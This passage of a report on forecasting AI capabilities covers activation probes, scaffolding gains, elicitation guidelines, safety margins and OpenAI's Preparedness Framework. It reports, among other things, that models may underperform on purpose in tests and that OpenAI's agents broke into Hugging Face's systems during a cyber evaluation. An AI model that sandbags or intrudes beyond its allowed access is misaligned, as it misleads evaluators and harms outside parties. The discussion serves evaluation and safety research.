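The researchers evaluated the yes-or-no predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. They evaluated the predictions of success rates by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the problems matches the measured order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

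### When the model reasons for longer

GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. The researchers also trained a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) and a classifier that used only the words in the question. The table shows the results on maths.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC: linear probe | AUROC: nonlinear probe | AUROC: words only | Rank correlation: linear probe | Rank correlation: nonlinear probe | Rank correlation: words only |
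|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

As the model solved more problems, the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the signal harder to read from the activations. The nonlinear probe's AUROC of 0.76 at high effort suggests that the information is still there in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read, but its rank correlation of 0.11 suggests that most of the information is gone.

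These two measures come from different problems, so they don't have to agree. The researchers had only 640 training problems for the rank correlations, and the nonlinear probe, which has hundreds of thousands of weights, may have memorised them.

The fall in the linear probe's results may also have little to do with the activations. The classifier that used only words got worse too, by 0.10 in AUROC and 0.17 in rank correlation. It had no access to the activations, so its decline must come from the questions and the labels. The linear probe's lead over this classifier in rank correlation barely changed, from 0.16 at low effort to 0.15 at high effort.

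There are several reasons why the labels may have become harder to predict:

- A more successful model leaves fewer failures to learn from. One of the sets had 6,000 training problems. If the success rates in the table also held there, the probe had about 800 failures to learn from at low effort and about 480 at high effort.
- The remaining failures may be less predictable. Longer reasoning may solve the problems that were obviously too hard at low effort and leave mainly slips.
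- Five runs give a rough estimate of a success rate. A problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time and one that it solves 98 per cent of the time would get the same measured rate in more than half of cases. The better the model, the more problems fall in this range.

The AUROC at high effort is also fragile because it averages three test sets, one of which, AIME 2025, has just 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so the AUROC for that set depends on where the probe ranked the two failures. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the set's AUROC by 0.5. If the three sets count equally, the average would change by about 0.17, more than the fall from 0.78 to 0.64.

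More effort hardly changed the model's success rate on programming problems (77, 77 and 79 per cent) or the probe's AUROC (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69). This weakly supports the view that the probe predicts less well when the mix of failures changes. Whatever the explanation, the probe's maths predictions were least reliable at the setting where the model did best, whose results an assessor most needs to foresee.

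The probes are still useful for choosing which model to use. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On one set of maths problems, this matched the best model's accuracy at about 30 per cent of the cost.

### From trivia to word problems

An assessor would get more out of a probe if it worked on tasks unlike those in its training. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with an even simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over trivia questions that it answered correctly, did the same for questions that it got wrong, and took the difference:

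w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question's score is the position of its activations along this direction. A set of 160 questions was enough to find a useful direction. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the direction also helped predict success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". On these questions, it did better than asking the model how confident it was and better than classifiers that used only the question's text, although one of those classifiers had done slightly better on the trivia itself.

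On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the direction predicted success little better than guessing, no matter how many trivia questions the researchers used to find it. The other methods did no better. The signal might predict success only on single-step tasks, since a sum takes one step and a word problem takes several. But word problems also differ from trivia in length and style, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

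Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes on maths problems to predict whether two small models would solve them by reasoning step by step. They balanced the sets so that guessing would be right half the time. Before the models generated their first token, the probes were right 60 to 76.4 per cent of the time. BERT, an older language model given only the problem text, was 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate. In five of the six tests, BERT's improvement over guessing was at least two thirds of the probe's.

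Probes did not always predict success better when they read the activations later. With Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, a probe that read them after the whole answer did no better than one that read them before the model began answering, but with Mistral-7B on algebra problems, reading later raised the probe's accuracy from 64.7 to 80.2 per cent.

### Whether a model's own activations are special

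If a probe picks up something about the model itself, it should predict the model's success better from that model's activations than from another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of similar size. For example, they trained one probe to predict Qwen's success from Qwen's own activations and another to predict it from Llama's activations on the same questions.

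On ordinary test sets, another model's activations usually predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. One reason is that the models succeeded and failed on the same questions 75 to 80 per cent of the time, so anything that predicts Llama's success also tends to predict Qwen's. The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions but none on maths, at any depth in the network.

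This makes sense for facts, because whether a model has memorised a person's birth year depends on its own training. On maths, the probes seem to respond mostly to how hard the question is, which other models' activations show equally well. An assessor who probes a new model may therefore learn little about its maths performance beyond what older models' activations already show. Linear probes could miss a private signal that is non-linear, but Ashuach and colleagues got similar results with non-linear probes.

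### Which abilities a request needs

Activations also contain information about the kind of help a task requires. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether fulfilling the request would change something in the world, as making a booking does. Linear probes on four models identified all three properties correctly for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of 920 test requests, before the models wrote anything.

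On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text-based classifiers by about 20 to 24 points, so they did not depend only on obvious words. One request asked how many cables a report called "Current Stock" listed but also stated the number, so the model did not need to look anything up. The same models did much worse when the researchers asked them to name the class in words.

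A scaffold designer could use such a probe to decide which tools to offer. The probe doesn't predict success, because its labels describe the request and would be the same for a model that couldn't use any of the tools.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested six models without tools and labelled every task that a model failed as one that needed a tool. Probes predicted this label before the model generated its first token, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. But a model might fail some of these tasks even with a tool, so the probes predict where a tool could help but not how much it would. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that activations also show whether a model is about to call a tool, but this doesn't establish whether the call will help.

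### Probes on agents over long runs

Each task discussed so far ends with a single answer, but an agent may work for hours. Several groups have tried to predict from the early part of a run whether it will succeed. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that the usual way of scoring these predictions is misleading.

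A predictor can have a high AUROC even if it can't tell which attempts at a given task will succeed. In one example, an agent solved one software repair in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Suppose a predictor scores every attempt with its task's average success rate. AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the predictor scores the success higher, with ties counting as half. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 of them correctly, because the success was on the easy task and the failure on the hard one. It ties on the 18 pairs where both attempts were at the same task, and it gets one pair wrong. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

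In the larger collections of runs, more than 99.9 per cent of the pairs consisted of runs on different tasks or by different models. A predictor of this type reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5 within a task. Among runs of the same model on the same task, early predictions from real monitoring methods, including probes on the activations, scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents. A monitor would need to score about 0.84 to 0.93 to save money by stopping bad runs early.

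*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found much the same on a well-known set of software repairs. A task's difficulty for other models predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while methods based on the record of the run reached about 0.62. The record did not measurably improve predictions that already accounted for the task's difficulty and the model's general ability.

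*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports more favourable results for activations, using a probe that checks an agent at every round and stops runs that look likely to fail. This saved considerable computation. Monitoring the agent's behaviour alone was consistently less effective, and adding behaviour to the probe gave no benefit. Some of the early signal could also reflect task difficulty. Detecting difficulty would still save computation, but it would not identify bad runs.

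These criticisms matter more for monitoring than for assessing a model before release. An assessor can accept not knowing which attempts will fail, and mainly wants to know which tasks a model can do. But the best predictors of that used results on the same tasks, from either the agent itself or other models. Such results would not be available for a task that nobody has tried, and would not reflect a scaffold that none of those models had used.

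### Labels from the scaffold that the probe should foresee

A success probe is trained on the results of earlier runs, which used a particular scaffold. To train a probe for a new scaffold, the assessor would have to run the model in that scaffold, which would already measure much of what the probe was supposed to predict.

What the assessor wants can be written as a conditional probability. Let H be the scaffold used in testing and H′ a better one. The probe estimates the first of these, and the forecast needs the second:

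P(success with H | h)

P(success with H′ | failure with H, h)

A good estimate of the first is little help in estimating the second, because the tasks that count for the second are all labelled as failures in the training data, even though they may be very different. The agent in the example above solved the harder software repair once in ten attempts, so a single test run would probably have given it the same label as a task with no chance of success. With 20 independent attempts and a way to check them, the agent would have about an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once.

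A new scaffold also changes the prompt, which changes the activations used as input to the probe. Even a perfect AUROC would not show the size of the gain, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the tasks. If a scaffold raised the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent without changing the order of the tasks, the probe's AUROC could be perfect before and after.

A probe may not need many examples from the new scaffold. If 160 trivia questions were enough for Cencerrado and colleagues, an assessor could run an expensive scaffold on a small sample of tasks, train a probe on the results, and use it to estimate the rest. This would save money, but the scaffold would still have to exist. A more ambitious assessor could train one probe on results from many scaffolds, with a description of each scaffold as an extra input, and test it on a scaffold left out of the training.

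Existing data would support a modest version of this test. In the algebra set that Afzal and colleagues balanced for Llama-3.1-8B, the model solved half the problems with step-by-step reasoning and 9 per cent without it. They trained their probe on the results with reasoning. To test whether a probe can forecast a gain, researchers could instead train it on the results without reasoning and check whether it picks out the problems that reasoning would solve. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a scaffold.

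### Many forward passes

Research on how networks compute their outputs mostly examines the prediction of a single token in one forward pass, but capabilities often involve many steps in sequence, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also describe it as an open problem to predict which missing abilities better prompts or fine-tuning could bring out.

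Researchers can read the activations at every step of a run, and some already do. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate probe for each step of an agent's run to distinguish activations associated with success from those associated with failure. *REVEAL* (2026) uses the outcomes of whole runs to choose when to steer an agent. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a probe for detecting faulty tool calls from the activations at the call's last token.

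These methods can help someone supervise an agent, but they can't forecast its work before the agent starts, because later activations depend on tool results that don't exist yet. The faulty-call probe, for example, works only after the model has written the call.

Activations from the model's first pass would be enough to predict success if they contained a plan for the rest of the work. There is little evidence that they do for long tasks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports inconclusive results from using a probe, a small neural network, to predict a model's later activations from its earlier ones. Another statistical measure was more informative, so this may be due to the limits of probes. Even a complete plan would have to change when an agent's command failed or a file turned out to be missing.

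### Tools that nobody has built yet

A model may stay in use for years and be run in scaffolds that don't exist yet, from which an assessor can't collect labels, prompts or tool results. A probe trained on today's scaffolds will reflect their weaknesses. For example, a probe trained on GPT-6 Astra's results in the Standard scaffold would have learned to predict failure on games that the model could play well once a scaffold kept its reasoning.

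The assessor could look for general abilities that a model would need in any scaffold, such as making single steps reliably, noticing mistakes and recognising what kind of help a task requires. Choo and colleagues show that activations can reveal something of this kind. The assessor could also imitate a future tool by giving the model the information the tool would return and testing whether the model can use it.

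This is probably the most practical response, but it has limited use as a forecast. All four models that Choo and colleagues tested contained the information about requests, and all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. If the information is that common, finding it can't show which models will gain most from a new scaffold. Imitating a tool is a behavioural test, and someone has to think of the tool first.

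### Would complete knowledge of the network be enough?

These are limits of current methods, and one could argue that a complete understanding of the network would remove them. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. A scaffold only gives the model inputs, so an inspector with complete understanding could work out the model's response to each prompt in turn, through to the end of the task.

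The argument is correct as far as it goes. In the notation used earlier, the model draws each action from π_θ( · | c(s_t) ), where c(s_t) is the part of the current state that the scaffold shows it. The next state depends on that action and on o_t, the result that the tools return:

s_(t+1) = H(s_t, a_t, o_t)

An inspector who knows the weights, the scaffold and how the tools will respond has enough information to determine the probability of every possible run, and therefore the expected score.

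A complete account of a model's computation already exists if its weights are downloadable, because the weights determine every forward pass exactly and anyone can calculate the result by running the model. To predict one attempt at a long task this way, an inspector would have to calculate tens of thousands of forward passes. The inspector would also have to work out what each command would return, such as which tests would fail on code the model had just written, and in practice this means running the commands. Because the model samples its actions at random, one such calculation gives only one possible run.

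Complete understanding would therefore help with forecasting only if it gave a shortcut. Some shortcuts exist. Meyerson and colleagues used a formula to predict the outcome of their million-step run. It worked because the steps were similar, the errors were nearly independent, and the researchers already had the scaffold's design.

No method can always predict whether a model will succeed using much less computation than the run itself. In theory, a transformer with no limit on its intermediate steps can simulate any computer program. Computer scientists have proved that some problems that a program can solve in a given number of steps can't be solved in far fewer by any other program. A method that always predicted the outcome with much less work would solve those problems faster than the proof allows. This limit applies to the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximate forecasts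 for ordinary software repairs, but even perfect knowledge of the weights doesn't guarantee one.

The agent's environment also makes success hard to predict, because websites change and people reply in unexpected ways, and information about these events isn't in the network. Sharkey and colleagues note that formal guarantees for agents would require a model of the agent's surroundings, which may be impossible to write down.

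Even if researchers could predict how well a model would do in any given scaffold, they would still have to find the best scaffold, which determines the elicitation gap. Even a 100-word prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10^400 possible versions. Understanding the model could narrow the search a great deal, for instance by showing that the model loses track of its goal when its history exceeds a certain length, but someone would still have to design a scaffold that solves that problem.

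Understanding a model's internals might be more useful for ruling abilities out. Sharkey and colleagues describe the hope that researchers could list every component of a network and confirm that none relates to, say, biological weapons. If they succeeded, they could exclude revealed gains, since a scaffold would have no finished ability to release. Composed and supplied gains are harder to exclude. For example, finding no knowledge of Kalamang in Gemini 1.5's weights would not have ruled out the translations it made with teaching material in its prompt. Ruling those out would require showing that the model lacked the general ability to learn from a text, and a model without that ability would be of little use.

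Current methods are far from producing such a list. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, says that these methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. A part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour in the test examples may not be the only part that can. Different explanations can also fit the same evidence. The survey gives the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. If such small networks took three attempts, a full account of a leading language model is unlikely to arrive soon.

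Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a network they examined and with which tools, so that "we found no such mechanism" is not mistaken for "no such mechanism exists". A claim about what a model can't do would also have to state which scaffolds, tools and budgets it covers.

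## Forecasts, safety margins and rules for gains not yet measured

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when neither testing nor inspection has established the limit of what it could do with a later scaffold. They can estimate how much later methods might add to the model's capabilities, leave a safety margin, and repeat the tests as methods improve.

### Gains measured in training compute

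An estimate can start from past gains, but these are hard to compare. Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the computing power (compute) used to train a model. The compute-equivalent gain is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from training alone.

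One survey of published results sorts methods for improving a model after its main training into five kinds. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
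| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through many possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A second network that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, more than 67 on harder maths | Unchanged |

Some of these methods change the model's weights, so the survey covers more than scaffolds. It also predates reasoning models, which developers train to do what the model in the prompting example had to be told to do.

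If C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute at which a model without the new method would reach the improved score, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Nobody trains a whole series of models just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound, which they could get whenever a small model with the method beat a larger one without it. In other cases they drew a simple scaling curve through two known scores, assuming that each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. If r times the compute adds G points, and the method adds g points, the formula becomes:

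compute-equivalent gain = r^(g/G)

In one example, a network trained to judge final answers chose among a model's solutions to maths problems. With about 200 times as much training compute, the score rose 20 points, from 52 to 72 per cent. Training the judge on every step of the reasoning instead added about 8 points, which is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

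The result depends heavily on how much extra training helps on that test. If 200 times the compute had added 40 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to only about 3 times the compute. If it had added 4 points, the improvement would have been equivalent to 40,000 times the compute. A very high value can therefore mean that the method works very well or that extra training helps little. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, the estimates ran from 6 on grade-school maths to 1.2 million on competition maths. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high.

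Most of the surveyed methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. But researchers tend to publish results on tests where their method does well, and the same method can be useless on other tasks. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, although a translation system was among its tools.

The unit also doesn't work for many agents. A model without tools can't operate laboratory equipment however long its developer trains it, so there is no C′. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead, but they had little data for this.

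Their finding about compute is more reliable. Fine-tuning for these methods typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, and many methods needed no fine-tuning. Far more people can therefore improve a leading model than can train one, and rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover these improvements.

### Forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best one

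Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results on public leaderboards.

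The gap between the levels was already large. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repair tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the tasks with the simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public scaffold known to use it. The best scaffolds generally gave the model more compute and were tailored to the test, for example with separate prompts for locating the bug, writing a test and trying again.

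The forecasts used two formulas. The first predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, from its release date. The second turns the rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The researchers fitted c and d to the best models at each date. They fitted e and f separately for each benchmark and level of elicitation. This gave the following forecasts:

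| Benchmark | Score in January 2026, simple scaffold | Score in January 2026, best scaffold | Date of reaching 90%, simple scaffold | Date of reaching 90%, best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On these figures, better elicitation was worth nearly two years of progress in software repair but only six months in cybersecurity. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap was smaller because people had worked far less on improving agents for that test. A small gap may therefore mean only that few people have tried to improve the agents. This is a particular problem with dangerous abilities, since those who try hardest to elicit them may not publish their results.

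When the researchers tested the method on older models, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, but some tests looked only two months ahead. The forecasts had wide margins. For SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffold, the 95 per cent interval for reaching 90 per cent ran from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, the interval for matching the human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress could be faster than they forecast, because they had fitted the curves mostly to models that did not reason at length.

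Later evidence is mixed on whether a simple scaffold would still be 33 points behind in 2026. The comparisons by METR and by Dan and colleagues found little difference between scaffolds for most models, but leaderboard entries for the same model still differed widely. These are different tests, so they can't be used to score the forecast. They suggest that how many points a simple scaffold loses depends on how simple it is, and a limit of 50 messages would probably lower a recent model's score.

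The high-elicitation curve combines newer models with newer scaffolds, so even an accurate forecast from it would predict only when the best available system will reach a certain score. An assessor needs to know how much one model will gain over the next two years while its weights stay the same. Testing that would mean running old models in new scaffolds, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

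### Sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them

An evaluator can also estimate the remaining gain by studying why a model fails. METR recommends this in its guidelines on elicitation, which belong to an example protocol that METR (2024) designed for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars. The aim is to estimate what a moderate effort would get out of the model without having to make the whole effort. Evaluators first work on a set of development tasks, then run the final test on other tasks. They treat each failure according to its type:

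- A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and the same easy fix would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the agent may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. The evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or simply count it as a success.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluators try to improve the agent on the development tasks, but any such failures that remain in the final test count against it.
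- A trade-off has an easy fix that might do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks each step very carefully may run out of tokens, but one told to hurry may make more mistakes. The evaluators can correct these failures in the final test, or do their best on the development tasks and let the rest count.

They can stop development once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

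A developer who wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities has an incentive to classify fixable failures as real limits of the model. METR therefore suggests that outsiders read the records of failed attempts and check the explanations. METR also considers it a sign of manipulation if the score falls noticeably after the evaluators exclude or repeat runs.

GPT-5 tends to end its work in Codex by offering further help. This is easy to classify as a spurious failure, because METR's guidelines include cases where the model assumes a human will do part of the task.

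GPT-6 Astra's memory losses on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to classify. METR lists the loss of important information through summarising or leaving out old text as a trade-off, but it counts difficulty fitting everything a long task requires into the context window as a real failure. Whether a failure looks real depends partly on which remedies the evaluator knows. An evaluator who chose the second label and found no remedy during development would have accepted the low score, although a better way of handling memory added at least 36 points.

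METR describes its advice as informed guesses. When it wrote the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure behave as it expected.

### How large a margin

At the end, METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, and that any safety margin they have calculated is sufficient. METR doesn't specify a size or formula for the margin. It suggested that its 2024 research on progressively stronger GPT-4 agents could help evaluators choose one, and its *autonomy evals guide* describes the results as a basis for "rough predictions".

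In the notation used earlier, let T be the score at which a model would count as dangerous. With a margin m, the developer takes precautions when:

B(M, H_test) + m ≥ T

The safety margin m protects against a better scaffold only if it is at least as large as the elicitation gap. The measured gaps range from almost nothing in METR's comparison to about 80 points for Astra, which is too much variation for one margin to suit every test. With a margin of 80 points, almost every model would count as dangerous, but 10 points would have been far too small for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

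A developer can also build the margin into the definition of success. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company has since rewritten. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and reached the danger threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

This rule covers some kinds of gain better than others. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts, so the rule reasonably allows for an attacker who can retry and check the results. It does not cover tasks that the model never completes alone but could complete if a scaffold joined the steps. For example, gpt-4.1-mini alone would not have met a 10 per cent threshold on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, or even a threshold of one success in a million.

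The safety margin could be smaller if the developer also tested the model on the separate steps of a task. But someone has to work out those steps first, which is much harder for a cyberattack or a research project than for a puzzle with a known solution.

### Testers who stand in for attackers

A developer could ask what a particular group of people could do with the model now, instead of predicting every future gain. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes when a test could answer this. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds test tasks that resemble the harmful ones or contain easier parts of them, and has a red team (testers who play the attacker) get the best performance they can from the model. The developer then estimates from the results how much harm real attackers could do.

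The argument depends on the red team being at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team fails after a serious effort, the terrorists would probably fail too.

This claim is about people as well as the model. It requires the red team to find a scaffold at least as good as the one attackers would find, even if a better one exists. Whether the team succeeds still depends on time, money and access. Even a highly skilled team could miss what an attacker with a larger token budget could do if it is limited to short attempts, as the tests by AISI and Irregular showed.

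The argument also covers only fixed conditions. The model may stay in use while researchers invent better scaffolds and training methods, and no red team can match their combined efforts. Redwood Research proposes that developers forecast such improvements or repeat the tests regularly. In each new round, the red team can use everything published since the last one, as attackers can, so it does not fall behind them.

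If tests are repeated, the margin has to cover only what attackers might gain before the next round and in the time the developer then needs to respond. This is much easier than covering every method anyone will ever invent.

The approach depends on the model staying secure on the developer's servers. If the weights are public or stolen, the developer can still discover that a new scaffold has made the model dangerous but can't withdraw the copies. The margin chosen before release must then cover the whole time anyone might use the model, and any fine-tuning they do. For the open models in the software tests by Dan and colleagues, for example, a later test could inform defenders but not restrict anyone who already had the weights.

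Even if the weights are secure, an attacker might have a better method and keep it secret, and a government's hackers might be more skilled than any red team a company could hire. In cybersecurity, as Wei and colleagues argued, one success may be enough to do the damage, so the discovery of such a method could come too late.

Elicitation also has to deal with models that hold back or perform below their best in tests. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem from human attackers. Fine-tuning a model on human solutions may not bring out its best performance, because its best strategy may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to imitate the experts might do worse than one left to work in its own way.

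### What OpenAI requires of its tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains several of these ideas, sets out how the company tests for abilities that could cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that speeds up its own development. Each area has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them during development too.

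Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tries to measure everything the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". The tests should also match the access users will have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, testers should fine-tune the model.

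Redwood Research describes elicitation as a way to find an upper limit, while OpenAI treats the result of any single round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The two positions are compatible because a strong red team may establish an upper limit on what particular attackers can do with the model today, and that result will still be a lower limit on what people can do with it once methods improve.

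OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but its rules for measuring capabilities set no numerical margin. Before a test, it decides which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. A group of company leaders then weighs the results and other evidence, such as the quality of the tests. They can allow for a poor scaffold, which would be impossible with a fixed margin, but outsiders can't check whether they left any margin.

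A new assessment is due when a new or updated product has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI's examples include:

- a new frontier model that it plans to release;
- an agent that is substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only employees use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as access to fine-tuning, the release of its weights or an important new feature;
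- a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

All of these examples begin with something OpenAI does. A much better scaffold built by somebody else would leave OpenAI's product unchanged, so it fits none of them. The framework covers it with a general commitment to follow changes in elicitation methods and reassess the tests "as needed". It sets no fixed interval for repeating the tests, although outside developers are a likely source of the gains the company can't foresee.

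The framework's account of how to measure capabilities doesn't mention inspecting the network's internals. OpenAI uses automated tests, followed where necessary by work such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and independent evaluations. Its leaders may request other investigations and consider all available evidence, so they could use a probe or a study of the model's activations. The rules don't specify how much weight such evidence would have, or whether it could outweigh a poor test result.

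Several of OpenAI's thresholds describe a model together with its tools. The Critical level for cybersecurity includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, meaning it could do such work "with the right tools and access". An assessor who examined the model only without tools could not have determined whether it had reached the threshold.

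By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It also says that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. These changes address a problem that testing before release can't solve, since a model may already have tools, a large budget and the opportunity to do harm while its developer is still measuring it.

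Laws now influence these policies too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

### A threshold based on the model alone

OpenAI's proposal from the end of November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, relies much more on model-level assessment. It recommends that the industry agree on capability thresholds, and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

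Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p_i )

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better predictions give a lower number.

A common measure such as perplexity has advantages for pacing the development of new models. A developer can calculate it during training, before anyone has built a scaffold, and without choosing tools or a token budget. But for the same weights and text, perplexity is the same whatever scaffold the model later runs in. Astra would have had the same perplexity in both of its ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds, despite the large gap between the scores.

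Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning and that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

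Perplexity could still help developers decide when a new model needs more thorough testing. It would be unsafe to treat it as an upper limit on what the model can do, because two people with the same weights could have very different scaffolds. The other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to measure the difference those scaffolds make, but OpenAI has not specified which evaluations developers should run, which scaffolds they should use or how often they should repeat the tests.
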